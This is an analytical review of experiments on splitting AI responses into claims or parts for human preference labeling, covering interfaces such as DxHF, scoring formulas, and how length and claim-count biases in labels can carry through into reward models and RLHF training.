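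Later work found that the principle does not hold for every problem. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten problems and found that dividing them improved accuracy in five of the six with very large answers. For the number of car accidents in a year, the typical error fell from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. But dividing the problems reduced accuracy in three of the four with smaller answers. For annual immigration from Argentina, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47.

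MacGregor and Armstrong recommend dividing a problem only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole and their errors aren't all in the same direction. For example, if two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. Responses may not meet these conditions. Claim 9 is easier to check than response B as a whole, but it is harder to judge from four separate claims than from a paragraph whether A explains why bread goes stale. And an annotator who is impressed by specific facts will overrate all of B's marginal claims, so the errors will add up instead of cancelling.

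### The experiment and its results

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, a crowdsourcing site. Each participant compared ten pairs of responses, five with DxHF and five with a plain interface that showed the two texts. The researchers varied which interface came first. The responses came from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations and preference labels published by Anthropic. A choice counted as correct if it matched the label in the dataset.

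Participants chose correctly 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% of the time with plain text (p = 0.029), a difference of about one correct answer in every 21 comparisons. They took 18 seconds longer per comparison with DxHF. No group spent that extra time on plain text, so some of the gain may come from taking longer.

When the researchers left out people who rated their certainty at 5 out of 5, the gain among the remaining 138 was 6.4 points (p = 0.006). This fits the idea that dividing a problem helps most when people are unsure. However, people rated their certainty after using each interface, and several said that DxHF made them more confident, so the interface may have affected who counted as uncertain.

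All of these figures depend on ten pairs of responses. If each pair appeared equally often in both interfaces, a rise of 47 points on one pair, or about 12 points on each of four pairs, would account for the entire gain. The significance test allows for differences between people but not between pairs, so another ten pairs could give quite a different result.

A second experiment, with 36 new participants, tested the fading and the links. Each person made three comparisons with the full interface, three without the links and three without the fading:

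| Version | Correct | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| Without links | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| Without fading | 63.0% | 3.81 |

With 108 answers per version, these percentages correspond to 72, 71 and 68 correct answers. The full interface led to only one more correct answer than the version without links, so we can learn almost nothing about either feature from the accuracy figures. The difference in usefulness ratings was statistically significant, but people can like a feature that doesn't improve their choices. Every version had the fading, the links or both. Nobody in either experiment saw a plain list of claims, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting.

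### The simulated annotators

Before recruiting anyone, Shi and colleagues ran the simulation mentioned earlier on 50 pairs of responses. They compared the total of a response's claim scores with a baseline, a single score from 0 to 1 that GPT-4 gave the whole response. A second version of the total counted only claims with a relevance of at least 0.3, and a third also gave extra weight to claims that closely matched one in the other response. They turned the scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplying each score by a number β.

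The number β, called rationality in the paper, controls how consistently the simulated annotator picks the response with the higher score. When β is 0, the annotator chooses at random, and when β is 10, it rarely picks the lower-scoring one.

When β was below 2, all three methods that used claims were more accurate than the baseline. Their accuracy levelled off when β was above 3. Shi and colleagues conclude that splitting helps unreliable annotators most. They attribute the plateau to noise, because the simulation weights all comparisons between claims equally, whereas people concentrate on some of them.

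The scale of the scores could explain much of this pattern. Two whole-response scores can differ by at most 1, but two totals can differ by several points. Suppose the model gives one response and each of its ten claims 0.8, and gives another response and each of its ten claims 0.6. With β at 1, the model chooses the first response 55% of the time using the whole-response scores, and 88% of the time using the totals, which are 8 and 6. The claim scores differ by the same 0.2 as the whole-response scores, but adding up ten of them has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Methods that use totals would therefore look better at low values of β and reach their limit sooner as β rises.

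This explanation would fail if the program averaged the claim scores instead of adding them. It also can't account for the method with both relevance and links staying the most accurate at every level of β, because scale hardly matters once the higher score nearly always wins. That advantage may be real, though 50 pairs is a small sample.

Adding up the scores also favours long lists, even when the extra claims are bad, because no claim can score below 0. If the claims that A and B share get the same scores in both lists, B's total can't be lower than A's, even if all five of B's additions are false.

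### What annotators read and skip

The better case for DxHF is that people miss things when they read paragraphs. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from the same dataset. The researchers blurred 1,000 response pairs so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over the words to read them, and recorded where the mouse went. Three people judged each pair.

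Participants rarely skipped words near the beginning of a response, but skipped more as it went on. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They reread something in 54% of comparisons, most often in the response they would choose. Many people seem to have made up their minds partway through and then checked their choice.

These readers would be especially likely to miss the error at the end of response B. But claim 9 is also last in the list of nine, so an annotator who doesn't finish paragraphs may miss it there too. Shi and colleagues did not record what their participants read, so nobody knows whether DxHF corrected this habit.

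However, skipping doesn't seem to do much damage. De Langis and colleagues found that pairs of annotators who agreed had read 58% of the words and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. Agreement was higher when people reread something, but lower when they went back and forth between the two responses, which DxHF's links encourage. The lower agreement is probably because close calls make people hesitate, but it's a reason not to assume that more comparing means better labels. Annotators read through a small moving window, which is slow and unnatural and may have made them skip more than usual.

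Studies of eye movements had broadly similar results. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used webcams to follow the gaze of 59 crowd workers. They paid most attention to the early part of a response, and the further they read into a response, the more likely they were to prefer it. Reading further may have made them like the response more, or they may have kept reading because they already liked it. They also read the response on the left faster than the one on the right. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) used a laboratory eye tracker and found that 24 participants did not look directly at about half of the words. Readers normally skip many short words and still take them in, so this need not mean the participants were careless.

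Chang and colleagues also come close to testing the list format. They instructed models, at random, to answer in bullet points, and found that this instruction did not help predict which response people preferred. This is weak evidence that bullet points don't matter, because if both models in a comparison got the same instruction, it could not have favoured either response. The models also wrote the bullet points themselves, so the content may have changed along with the layout.

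### Whether the gain could hide a bias

Shi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original labels, so higher accuracy could reflect either better judgement or a bias shared with the original annotators. According to de Langis and colleagues, only one person labelled each pair in HH-RLHF, after reading the whole texts. The dataset's creators reported 63% agreement with their annotators, and de Langis and colleagues' participants matched the labels 59% of the time. The 61.6% accuracy for plain text is therefore about what any group of annotators would achieve, and many of the answers counted as wrong are probably reasonable disagreements. If claims helped people notice an error that the original annotator had missed, their measured accuracy would fall.

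A preference for length could have the opposite effect. In de Langis and colleagues' sample of the dataset, the chosen responses averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues found that preferred responses were longer in another dataset too. If lists of claims push annotators towards the longer response, annotators will match the existing labels more often without judging any better.

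A bias towards longer lists of claims could produce almost exactly the gain in accuracy that Shi and colleagues found. If the response labelled "correct" had more claims in seven of the ten pairs, and showing the claims moved 12 in every 100 people towards the longer list, accuracy would rise by 12 points in those seven pairs and fall by 12 in the other three, for an average gain of 4.8 points. If the pairs were split five and five, the same bias would leave the average unchanged. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the number of claims affects preferences. Shi and colleagues do not report how many claims each response had or whether people moved towards the longer list.

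A shift of 12 points would be surprisingly large for these responses, though, because Shi and colleagues' length filter kept only pairs that differed by 30 words or fewer. Response B makes nine claims in 99 words, so 30 words is about three claims. If each claim raised a response's support by 5%, as in the earlier illustration, three extra claims would raise its share of the votes from 50% to only 54%. A claim-count effect probably explains part of the gain at most. Because of the filter, we also can't learn from the study what happens when one list is twice as long as the other. The filter would have excluded the bread responses, which differ by 50 words.

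They also removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. This was sensible for a study of ordinary crowd workers, but it leaves open whether lists help people catch factual errors, which is the main way splitting could favour response A.

The study also used only one extractor, and the number of claims varies even when people do the splitting. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025) revised its instructions several times, but people and language models still differed in how finely they divided the same German administrative documents.

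The fading and the links may also have altered any effect of the number of claims. Fading makes marginal claims less noticeable, so B's list might have looked more like five claims than nine. The links could have strengthened the effect, because they show which claims have no counterpart in the other response, and in the experiments on value, people who compared options side by side tended to give credit for mediocre extras. A plain list could therefore produce a larger or smaller shift than DxHF.

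Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DxHF might introduce its own bias through the language model that selects which points to highlight. They tried to limit this by keeping the claims faithful to the text and in their original order, and letting annotators return to the full responses. These precautions reduce the risk that the model will misrepresent a response, but they don't address the number of claims and do little about the effect of reading a list. Annotators may also lose the overall impression of a text, as the participant mentioned earlier warned. Shi and colleagues accept that DxHF is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style, which is a serious limitation for RLHF.

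No later experiment on this format seems to exist. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) describes DxHF again and compares it with five other interfaces, but reports no new results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides some related evidence on what happens when a model guides people's attention. Participants used an assistant that split a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and judged whether each claim was true. They relied too much on the assistant when they saw its verdicts and confidence, but not when they saw only the search results and quotations.

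DxHF's fading shows annotators a model's opinion of which claims matter, though not of which response is better, and they could easily defer to it. Jain and colleagues also found that once people had practised the task, the evidence stopped helping and the more opinionated kinds of help began to make them less accurate. Shi and colleagues' participants made only five comparisons with DxHF in the main experiment, so the gain might not last among people who label responses every day.

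## Experiments in which annotators scored responses part by part

When annotators score the parts of a response and a formula combines the scores, which response wins depends on the formula as well as on the annotators. Four studies have compared such scores with judgements of whole texts. Both methods ranked the sources of the texts in the same order in one study, but at least some of the order changed in the other three. The parts were mostly clauses, sentences or criteria. Only the study of research reports used claims that a language model had picked out, and only to check their citations. The studies are therefore better evidence about scoring parts in general than about the number of claims.

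### Clauses and sentences

Researchers have rarely had people score long summaries part by part. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers and found only 44 in which people judged long summaries. In 37 of those, people judged each summary as a whole, and in six they judged smaller units. *LongEval* then tested both formats on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. In one format, annotators rated how faithful the whole summary was to its source. In the other, they marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of clauses marked faithful.

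Annotators differed less when they judged clauses than when they judged whole summaries. For the story summaries, the standard deviation between their scores fell from 18.5 to 6.8 points on a 100-point scale. In both formats, the human-written summaries scored highest, and the two models ranked in the same order behind them.

Averaging alone could produce most of that drop. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator misjudges one clause in ten at random. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 7 points, because many of the errors cancel. Errors that all annotators share would not cancel, so closer agreement doesn't show that the scores are less biased. The task also suited the method because annotators only had to look for factual errors, as in Yu and colleagues' work on image descriptions.

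In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether scoring by parts also helps with other qualities. They collected three answers to each of 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app, one from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six other physicians annotated the answers, with three judging each one. In the whole-answer format, they rated how far they agreed that the answer was correct, was relevant to the question and communicated risks. In the sentence format, they rated up to six sentences from the answer on the same three points, with the rest of the answer in view. Each annotator used both formats on the same answers, so differences between annotators can't explain the results.

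The table gives each source's average score from 0 to 1, first for whole answers and then for sentences. Length is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Source of the answer | Average length | Correctness | Relevance | Communicates risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 → 0.99 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.20 → 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.31 |

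On correctness, the physicians' answers were clearly last when annotators rated whole answers, but level with GPT-4's and ahead of Llama's when they rated individual sentences. On relevance, the physicians' answers came last in both formats, but the gap to Llama's shrank from 0.24 to 0.10. On risks, a gap of 0.35 almost disappeared. The shortest answers therefore gained on the longest ones on all three criteria.

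### Length, unpacking or omissions

Bologna and colleagues suggest that length misled the annotators. A longer answer seems more informative, and annotators may have credited it for this even when asked only whether it was correct. Someone who rates one sentence at a time has less opportunity to make that mistake.

The differences in length only partly fit this explanation. GPT-4's answers averaged only 18 tokens longer than the physicians' but scored 0.14 higher on correctness when rated as wholes. Llama's answers were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's but scored barely higher. Something else about the models' answers, such as their style, probably contributed, a possibility Bologna and colleagues also mention.

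Unpacking explains the results less well. If splitting makes errors seem more probable, as support theory predicts, correctness scores should fall, most of all for long answers. The longest answers did worst relative to the others, but no source's score fell, and the physicians' score rose by 21 points. If unpacking made the annotators more suspicious, a stronger effect outweighed it.

Another possible cause is that short answers leave things out. An annotator may mark down a whole answer for omitting something important, but the omission doesn't make any of the remaining sentences false. An answer to the bread question that said only "Bread goes hard faster in a fridge" would pass a sentence-by-sentence check without explaining anything. Bologna and colleagues' definition of correctness didn't mention completeness, so by their instructions the sentence ratings were fairer to short answers.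 A developer who wanted one label for overall quality would still have to measure omissions separately. The study can't separate the effect of omissions from that of length, because the researchers compared answers from different sources rather than varying the length of the same answer.

The formula can't explain the physicians' gain on correctness either. Bologna and colleagues describe a rule under which one incorrect sentence makes the whole answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence is enough to make it relevant. They imply, but don't state, that the scores in the table come from this rule. If so, the physicians' correctness scores rose even though the rule made it harder for an answer to count as correct. The penalty for length would also have been small, since annotators rated at most six sentences. If each sentence had a 1.2% chance of being marked incorrect, a four-sentence answer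 would count as correct 95% of the time and a six-sentence answer 93%.

If one relevant sentence were enough, as the rule says, nearly every answer should have passed on relevance, but the physicians' answers scored only 0.64. That score would be easier to explain if it were an average of the sentence ratings. Many useful sentences give background or advice without addressing the question directly, so they lower an average even when the answer as a whole is relevant. In the bread example, the statement that recrystallising starch draws water out of the gluten might get a low rating on its own, although the explanation needs it.

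Agreement between annotators also depended on what they were rating. Bologna and colleagues measured it on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For correctness, agreement rose from 0.74 for whole answers to 0.90 for individual sentences, and was 0.88 after the rule combined the sentence ratings. For relevance, it fell from 0.71 to 0.32 for individual sentences and 0.29 for the combined ratings. Their explanation is that an annotator can check a fact in isolation, but relevance depends on how the sentences work together. One annotator complained that rating a highlighted sentence was tricky because they still had to read it in context.

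Agreement on correctness may have risen partly because nearly all the sentences were correct, and annotators who mark almost everything as correct will agree even if they read carelessly. Bologna and colleagues also had each annotator rate six answers a second time. On correctness, annotators agreed with their own earlier ratings 97% of the time for whole answers but only 86% of the time for sentences. Six answers are too few to settle the matter, but the lower figure for sentences is a reason not to treat agreement between annotators as proof of accuracy. Rating by sentence also took almost twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239.

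### Rubrics and preferences in legal work

Unlike these two studies, *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected preference labels. It compared them with scores from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points. The study recruited 51 lawyers and used 30 tasks, such as analysing a court order or revising a clause in a contract. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three outputs for each task, with instructions to make one "excellent", one "good" and one "intermediate" in respects such as depth, precision and completeness. A lawyer then either compared the three outputs in pairs or scored each one with the task's rubric.

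Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order. They pooled the lawyers' judgements on each task and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is exactly as intended and −1 if it is reversed. It averaged 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics. They also calculated a win rate, the share of individual comparisons that the higher-level output won. It was 0.669 for preferences and 0.542 for rubrics. Guessing would give 0.5.

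The win rate is the better guide to a single preference label. Pooling makes preferences look almost perfect because a majority of lawyers can find the right order even if each lawyer is right only two times in three. The format often changed the winner. Preferences put the excellent level above the intermediate one in 29 of the 30 tasks, but rubric scores did so in only 17, so the two methods disagreed in at least 12 tasks.

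However, unlike a list of claims, a rubric takes its criteria from the task. Annotators score both outputs on the same criteria, so a longer output doesn't get more lines. A rubric for the bread question might give one point for mentioning recrystallisation and another for saying that it happens faster in the cold, and deduct one for a false statement. Response A would score 2 and response B would score 1. B would earn nothing for its claims about Boussingault or mould, however many an extractor found. Rubrics can therefore show what happens when annotators split quality into separate criteria, but they can't produce a claim-count effect.

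The lawyers also saw outputs one at a time when they scored with the rubrics, but two side by side when they gave preferences. The experiments on value showed that people who see two options tend to give credit for mediocre extras that would count against an option judged alone. Yang and colleagues' results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from scoring parts and how much from judging outputs separately.

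The rubrics may have missed much of what separated the outputs, and different rubrics might have captured more of it. In about three quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, both outputs got the same number of points. When the researchers compared excellent outputs with intermediate ones, the excellent output got more points on a criterion 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

### The length-reversal test

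The output intended to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Each method's win rate is therefore also close to the rate at which it favoured the longer output, which was about two-thirds for preferences and only slightly more than half for rubrics.

To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues took 300 pairs that 12 of the lawyers had already judged, replaced the weaker output in each with a new version at the same intended level, and asked those lawyers to judge the pairs again. The old version had been shorter than the excellent output, and the new one was longer by about the same number of words. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the old version 1,200, the new version would have about 2,800.

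The lawyers had chosen the excellent output 70.3% of the time. After the reversal, they chose it 43.7% of the time, so they now usually preferred the output intended to be worse.

Yang and colleagues divided the original advantage into a part associated with length, L, and a remainder, Q. They assumed that being longer had helped the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter now hurt it:

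Before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

After: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

L is half the difference between the two results, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 94%.

Some of this may not be bias. A longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions and give more reasons, so the new versions may have been better as well as longer. But the model that wrote them was told to make them merely good or intermediate, so they probably got some votes just for being longer.

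The lawyers did not seem to give more credit for a greater difference in length. In the original comparisons, the higher-level output won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. This doesn't fit a simple sum, in which each extra point would win a response more votes. The lawyers may have noticed only which output was longer, or stopped giving credit after a certain amount.

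By this calculation, lawyers would have chosen the excellent output 57% of the time if the two outputs had been equally long. That is only a little above the rubrics' 54%, although the rubric figure comes from different judgements, in which the better output was almost always longer. Preferences may therefore have matched the intended order so well largely because the outputs meant to be better were also longer.

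These lawyers read ordinary text, which means length affects preference labels even when responses aren't split into claims. A list that grows with the response might strengthen that effect, while a fixed list of criteria might weaken it.

### Experts and long research reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' overall rankings of long reports with the average of four separate scores. Six AI systems wrote the reports in answer to research questions, mostly in computer science. The four scores measured whether a report included the necessary points, whether its paragraphs were relevant, whether its claims had support from their citations and whether each citation supported its claim.

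The best and worst of the six systems were the same in the experts' rankings and by averaged score, but the order of the others changed. Elicit, a research tool, rose from fifth in the experts' rankings to second by averaged score, and OpenAI's system fell from third to fifth.

These results show that the two procedures can produce different winners, but not that scoring by parts caused the difference. A language model gave the four scores, while people gave the rankings. Hwang and colleagues also suspect that converting Elicit's reports to a common format made them less appealing.

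In a smaller part of the study, covering 45 questions, the same experts scored each report on the separate measures and then ranked the reports overall. Some experts' rankings closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while others' followed their scores for citations. Hwang and colleagues conclude that experts have different ideas of a good report. A formula that gives every measure the same weight will therefore misrepresent at least some experts' preferences, even if they score every part accurately. Because the experts ranked the reports just after scoring the parts, their rankings may have matched their scores more closely than they otherwise would have.

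The relevance score, the share of paragraphs that addressed the question, is the closest equivalent to a penalty for response B's marginal claims. Of the four scores, it predicted the experts' preferences worst, agreeing with them on only 34.5% of pairs, with ties as a third possible result. The experts may not have minded irrelevant paragraphs when they judged a whole report. The model may also have flagged the wrong paragraphs, since its relevance scores agreed only moderately with the experts' own.

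### How the formula can decide the winner

Researchers combine ratings in several ways. Krishna and colleagues used the share of clauses that passed, while Yu and colleagues counted rejected claims. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, reports three separate measures: the share of a summary's sentences that are correct, the share of important facts that the summary covers, and the share of its sentences that contain an important fact.

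The next table applies these and other rules to the bread example, using claims instead of sentences. Claims 1 to 4 count as the important facts. In the twelve-claim column, the extractor has split B's true but marginal material into three more claims.

| Rule | A | B, nine claims | B, twelve claims | Winner | Winner if the scorer misses the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of accepted claims | 4 | 8 | 11 | B | B |
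| Minus the number of rejected claims | 0 | −1 | −1 | A | Tie |
| Share of claims accepted | 100% | 89% | 92% | A | Tie |
| One rejected claim fails the response | Pass | Fail | Fail | A | Tie |
| Share of important facts covered | 100% | 100% | 100% | Tie | Tie |
| Share of claims that state an important fact | 100% | 44% | 33% | A | A |

B scores higher only on the number of accepted claims, and its lead grows when the extractor splits the text more finely. Finer splitting has the opposite effect on the share of claims that state an important fact, where B loses another 11 points even though its text hasn't changed. The share of important facts covered doesn't depend on how the extractor splits the response, because those facts come from a separate list. But this measure leaves out everything else the response says, including errors.

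Counting rejected claims looks safe in the table because the scorer never rejects a true claim there. Suppose claim 9 were true, so that neither response contained an error, but the scorer wrongly rejected 5% of all claims. A would lose 0.2 points on average, and B would lose 0.45 points with nine claims or 0.6 with twelve. The rule would penalise B for its length and for how the extractor divided it. If B did contain a false statement and the extractor split it into two false claims, the rule would penalise B twice for the same error.

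Dividing by the number of claims removes this penalty but can favor a response with more errors. Suppose claim 4, which both responses contain, were also false. A would have one rejected claim in four (25%), and B would have two in nine (22%). B repeats A's error and adds one of its own, but it would score better by percentage because its true but marginal claims dilute the errors. A would score better on a count of rejected claims.

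Yu and colleagues tried both rules on image descriptions. Human judges agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs under the count, but only 83.3% under the percentage. Ties counted as agreement, which raised both figures. The percentages would be consistent with a sample of only 30 pairs, with agreement on 29 and 25 of them, so the difference may be less certain than it looks.

The choice of rule also affected the trained model. On one test, the model trained on labels from the count described objects that weren't in the image in 13.3% of its responses, compared with 27.1% for the model trained on labels from the percentage. This is good evidence for the count when the aim is to avoid false statements. However, the test recorded whether a response contained any such error, so, like the count, it favours responses that make fewer claims.

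Yu and colleagues' length filter, described earlier, reduces the risk that the model learns to write short responses. But the filter only balances average word count across the dataset, so the winner in a single pair can still be the response with fewer claims. Even two responses of equal length can contain different numbers of claims.

### AI judges in both formats

Bologna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the physicians' instructions, had it rate the same texts in both formats, and measured how well its ratings agreed with the physicians'. Compared with rating whole answers, rating single sentences improved agreement on correctness and risks but reduced it on relevance. When they used the rule described above to combine the sentence ratings, however, agreement was lower than for whole answers on all three. They did not report whether GPT-4o ranked the three sources differently in the two formats.

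Yang and colleagues tested eight models on the legal tasks, and all eight recovered the intended order better with preferences than with rubrics. The table shows the win rates for four of them and for the lawyers:

| Judge | Preferences | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.702 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.890 | 0.465 |

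Claude Opus 4.8 chose the higher-level output in 89% of direct comparisons but gave it the lower rubric score slightly more often than not, which is what a win rate below 0.5 means. The models' high preference figures don't prove that they are better judges than the lawyers, because the higher-level outputs were nearly always longer and the length-reversal test included only lawyers. An earlier version of Claude also wrote all the outputs, which may have helped Claude recognise what the instructions had asked for.

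GPT-5.4's rubric scores show how the formula reversed the order:

| Intended level | Points added | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The excellent outputs gained the most points from GPT-5.4 but also lost the most, and ended up last. They were the longest, so GPT-5.4 had more to reward and criticise. When Yang and colleagues left out the deductions, the excellent outputs beat the intermediate ones in 83% of tasks instead of 37%. With the lawyers' scores, the same change raised the figure only from 57% to 63%. The deductions therefore mattered far more for GPT-5.4, which found more faults in longer texts.

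## What shifted labels would do to a reward model, and how to measure the shift

Developers train a reward model on many thousands of labels, so random mistakes by annotators largely cancel out, but a small shift that always favours the same kind of response does not. If annotators lean towards whichever response has the longer list of claims, the reward model will learn to score responses higher for listing more claims.

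### A term for the number of claims

The size of the claim-count effect is unknown, but one way to follow its consequences is to add a term to the Bradley–Terry formula. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of claims on the two lists, the log-odds of preferring A become

r_A − r_B + γ × ln(n_A / n_B)

The number γ (gamma) sets the strength of the effect. When γ is zero, the number of claims doesn't matter. Annotators favour the longer list when γ is positive and the shorter one when it is negative, as might happen if they were looking for errors.

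Suppose two responses are equally good, but one has 12 claims and the other has 4. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so the response with 12 claims wins 52.7% of the time if γ is 0.1 and 58.2% if γ is 0.3. In the bread example, with nine claims for B and four for A, a γ of 0.3 would cut a 60% majority for A to 54%, and a γ of 0.5 would produce a tie.

Because of the logarithm, the effect depends on the ratio of the counts, so going from 4 claims to 8 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. In the earlier illustration, where each claim added 5% to a response's support, the effect grows much faster for long lists. Even logarithmic growth may be too fast, since the lawyers in the legal study gave no more credit for a large difference in length than for a small one. The formula is only an illustration, and a test would have to check its shape as well as the value of γ.

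### What the reward model would learn

The log-odds can also be written as

(r_A + γ × ln n_A) − (r_B + γ × ln n_B)

This is again a difference between two scores, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model fits the shifted labels perfectly, but it scores every response γ × ln n above its quality. The reward model sees only the response, not the list of claims, but it can learn roughly how many claims a text will produce because the same extractor usually treats similar texts alike. If γ is 0.3, it will score a response with 12 claims 0.33 higher than an equally good one with 4. Testing the model on fresh labels won't reveal the problem if those labels come from the same interface.

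Collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias either. For that pair, 100 independent labels would estimate the difference in scores with a standard error of about 0.20, so the bias would be hard to tell from noise. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the estimate stays near 0.33 instead of the correct value of zero. Yang and colleagues make the same point about rubrics, whose average scores settle on whatever the criteria reward, however many people apply them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) notes that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

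Training the language model can then turn a small bias into a large change in behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that such training, at its optimum, multiplies each response's original probability by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. The claim-count term therefore multiplies the probability of a response with n claims by n^(γ/β). If γ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, this is n³, and a response with 12 claims gains a factor of 27 over one with 4.

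Real training only approximates this result, and it amplifies true differences in quality just as strongly. A response that was better by 0.33 would gain the same factor of 27. But training would also favor tripling the number of claims even if that lowered quality by up to 0.33.

### When splitting would help and when it would distort

Splitting is most likely to help when annotators would otherwise miss something. De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words as a response went on, so lists of claims should be most useful for long responses with a fault near the end. Shi and colleagues similarly report that many participants in the DxHF experiment liked the interface for complicated questions but preferred plain text for simple ones.

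Whether splitting helps also depends on the criterion. When physicians judged parts separately, they agreed more about correctness but less about relevance. Judging parts separately also made Yu and colleagues' labels more accurate. A developer who wants labels for coherence or quality of explanation has little reason to split responses.

The bias disappears when two responses have the same number of claims, because the ratio of the counts is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. DxHF's gain in accuracy came from pairs of similar length. The risk from unequal counts is greatest when a formula adds up the scores, as in the bread example.

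Splitting also distorts labels if the extractor changes what a response says, as when claims from Huang and colleagues' medical answers lost their conditions.

A pair will often meet conditions of both kinds, as A and B do with their hidden error and unequal counts. Suppose that annotators who notice the error choose A 80% of the time and the rest choose at random. If a third of them notice it in the paragraph, A gets 60% of the votes. If two thirds notice it in the list, A's share should rise to 70%, but a γ of 0.3 cuts it to 65%, which is still better than the paragraph's 60%. If the list doesn't help any more of them notice the error, A's share drops to 55%. With these numbers, splitting is worthwhile only if at least half of the annotators notice the error in the list.

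If annotators score the parts, developers can avoid unequal counts by having them score the same number from each response. Bologna and colleagues found that ratings based on three sentences per answer correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and took about as long as rating the whole answer. But three claims drawn at random from B's nine would include the false one only a third of the time, so most labels for this pair would not reflect the error, although the average over many random draws would.

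### Length bias in preference data and reward models

There is much more evidence about length than about the number of claims. In 2023, *Loose lips sink ships* reported a strong correlation between length and reward across 4,000 responses. Its reward model was trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the collection from which Shi and colleagues took their pairs. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length term to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) describes their method and a simpler one that subtracts a length penalty from the reward.

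People's preference for length varies between settings. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes by members of the public on answers from AI systems that search the web. It added differences in length and other features to the Bradley–Terry model, as with the claim-count term above. The coefficient for length was 0.334, enough to turn an even split into 58% for a response one unit longer on the paper's normalised scale. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was 0.156.

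The same study has a result that is closer to counting claims. Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to split the responses in about 800 conversations into claims with their citations and check whether each source supported its claim. Irrelevant citations had nearly the same coefficient as supporting ones (0.273 and 0.285). Users seem to have rewarded citations without checking them, and annotators might treat lines in a list the same way. But the data are correlational, and responses with many citations may have been better in other ways.

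*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions, collected on a platform called SciArena. Length had no significant effect, and an increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered a response's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points. A similar increase in content that the other response lacked raised it by 4.2 points. An apparent preference for length may therefore be partly a preference for more information, which is reasonable if the information is useful. Expertise alone doesn't explain why these votes differed from the public's, since length strongly affected the lawyers' choices.

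*SciArena* (2025) reports an earlier analysis that found a small effect in the opposite direction, with a coefficient of +0.039 for the number of citations. Hou and colleagues controlled for length, content and the variety of sources, and may have used a different selection of votes. The sign can change with the analysis, which is a good reason not to estimate γ from ordinary preference data, where responses with more claims also differ in many other ways.

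Reward models can also amplify patterns in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more list-like. On average, these features correlated at −0.12 with people's preferences but +0.36 with a reward model's. Vague responses made many general claims instead of a few specific ones, and reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs testing vagueness. The human judgements covered only 100 pairs per feature, but a reward model might favour long lists of weak claims more strongly than the annotators who produced its labels did.

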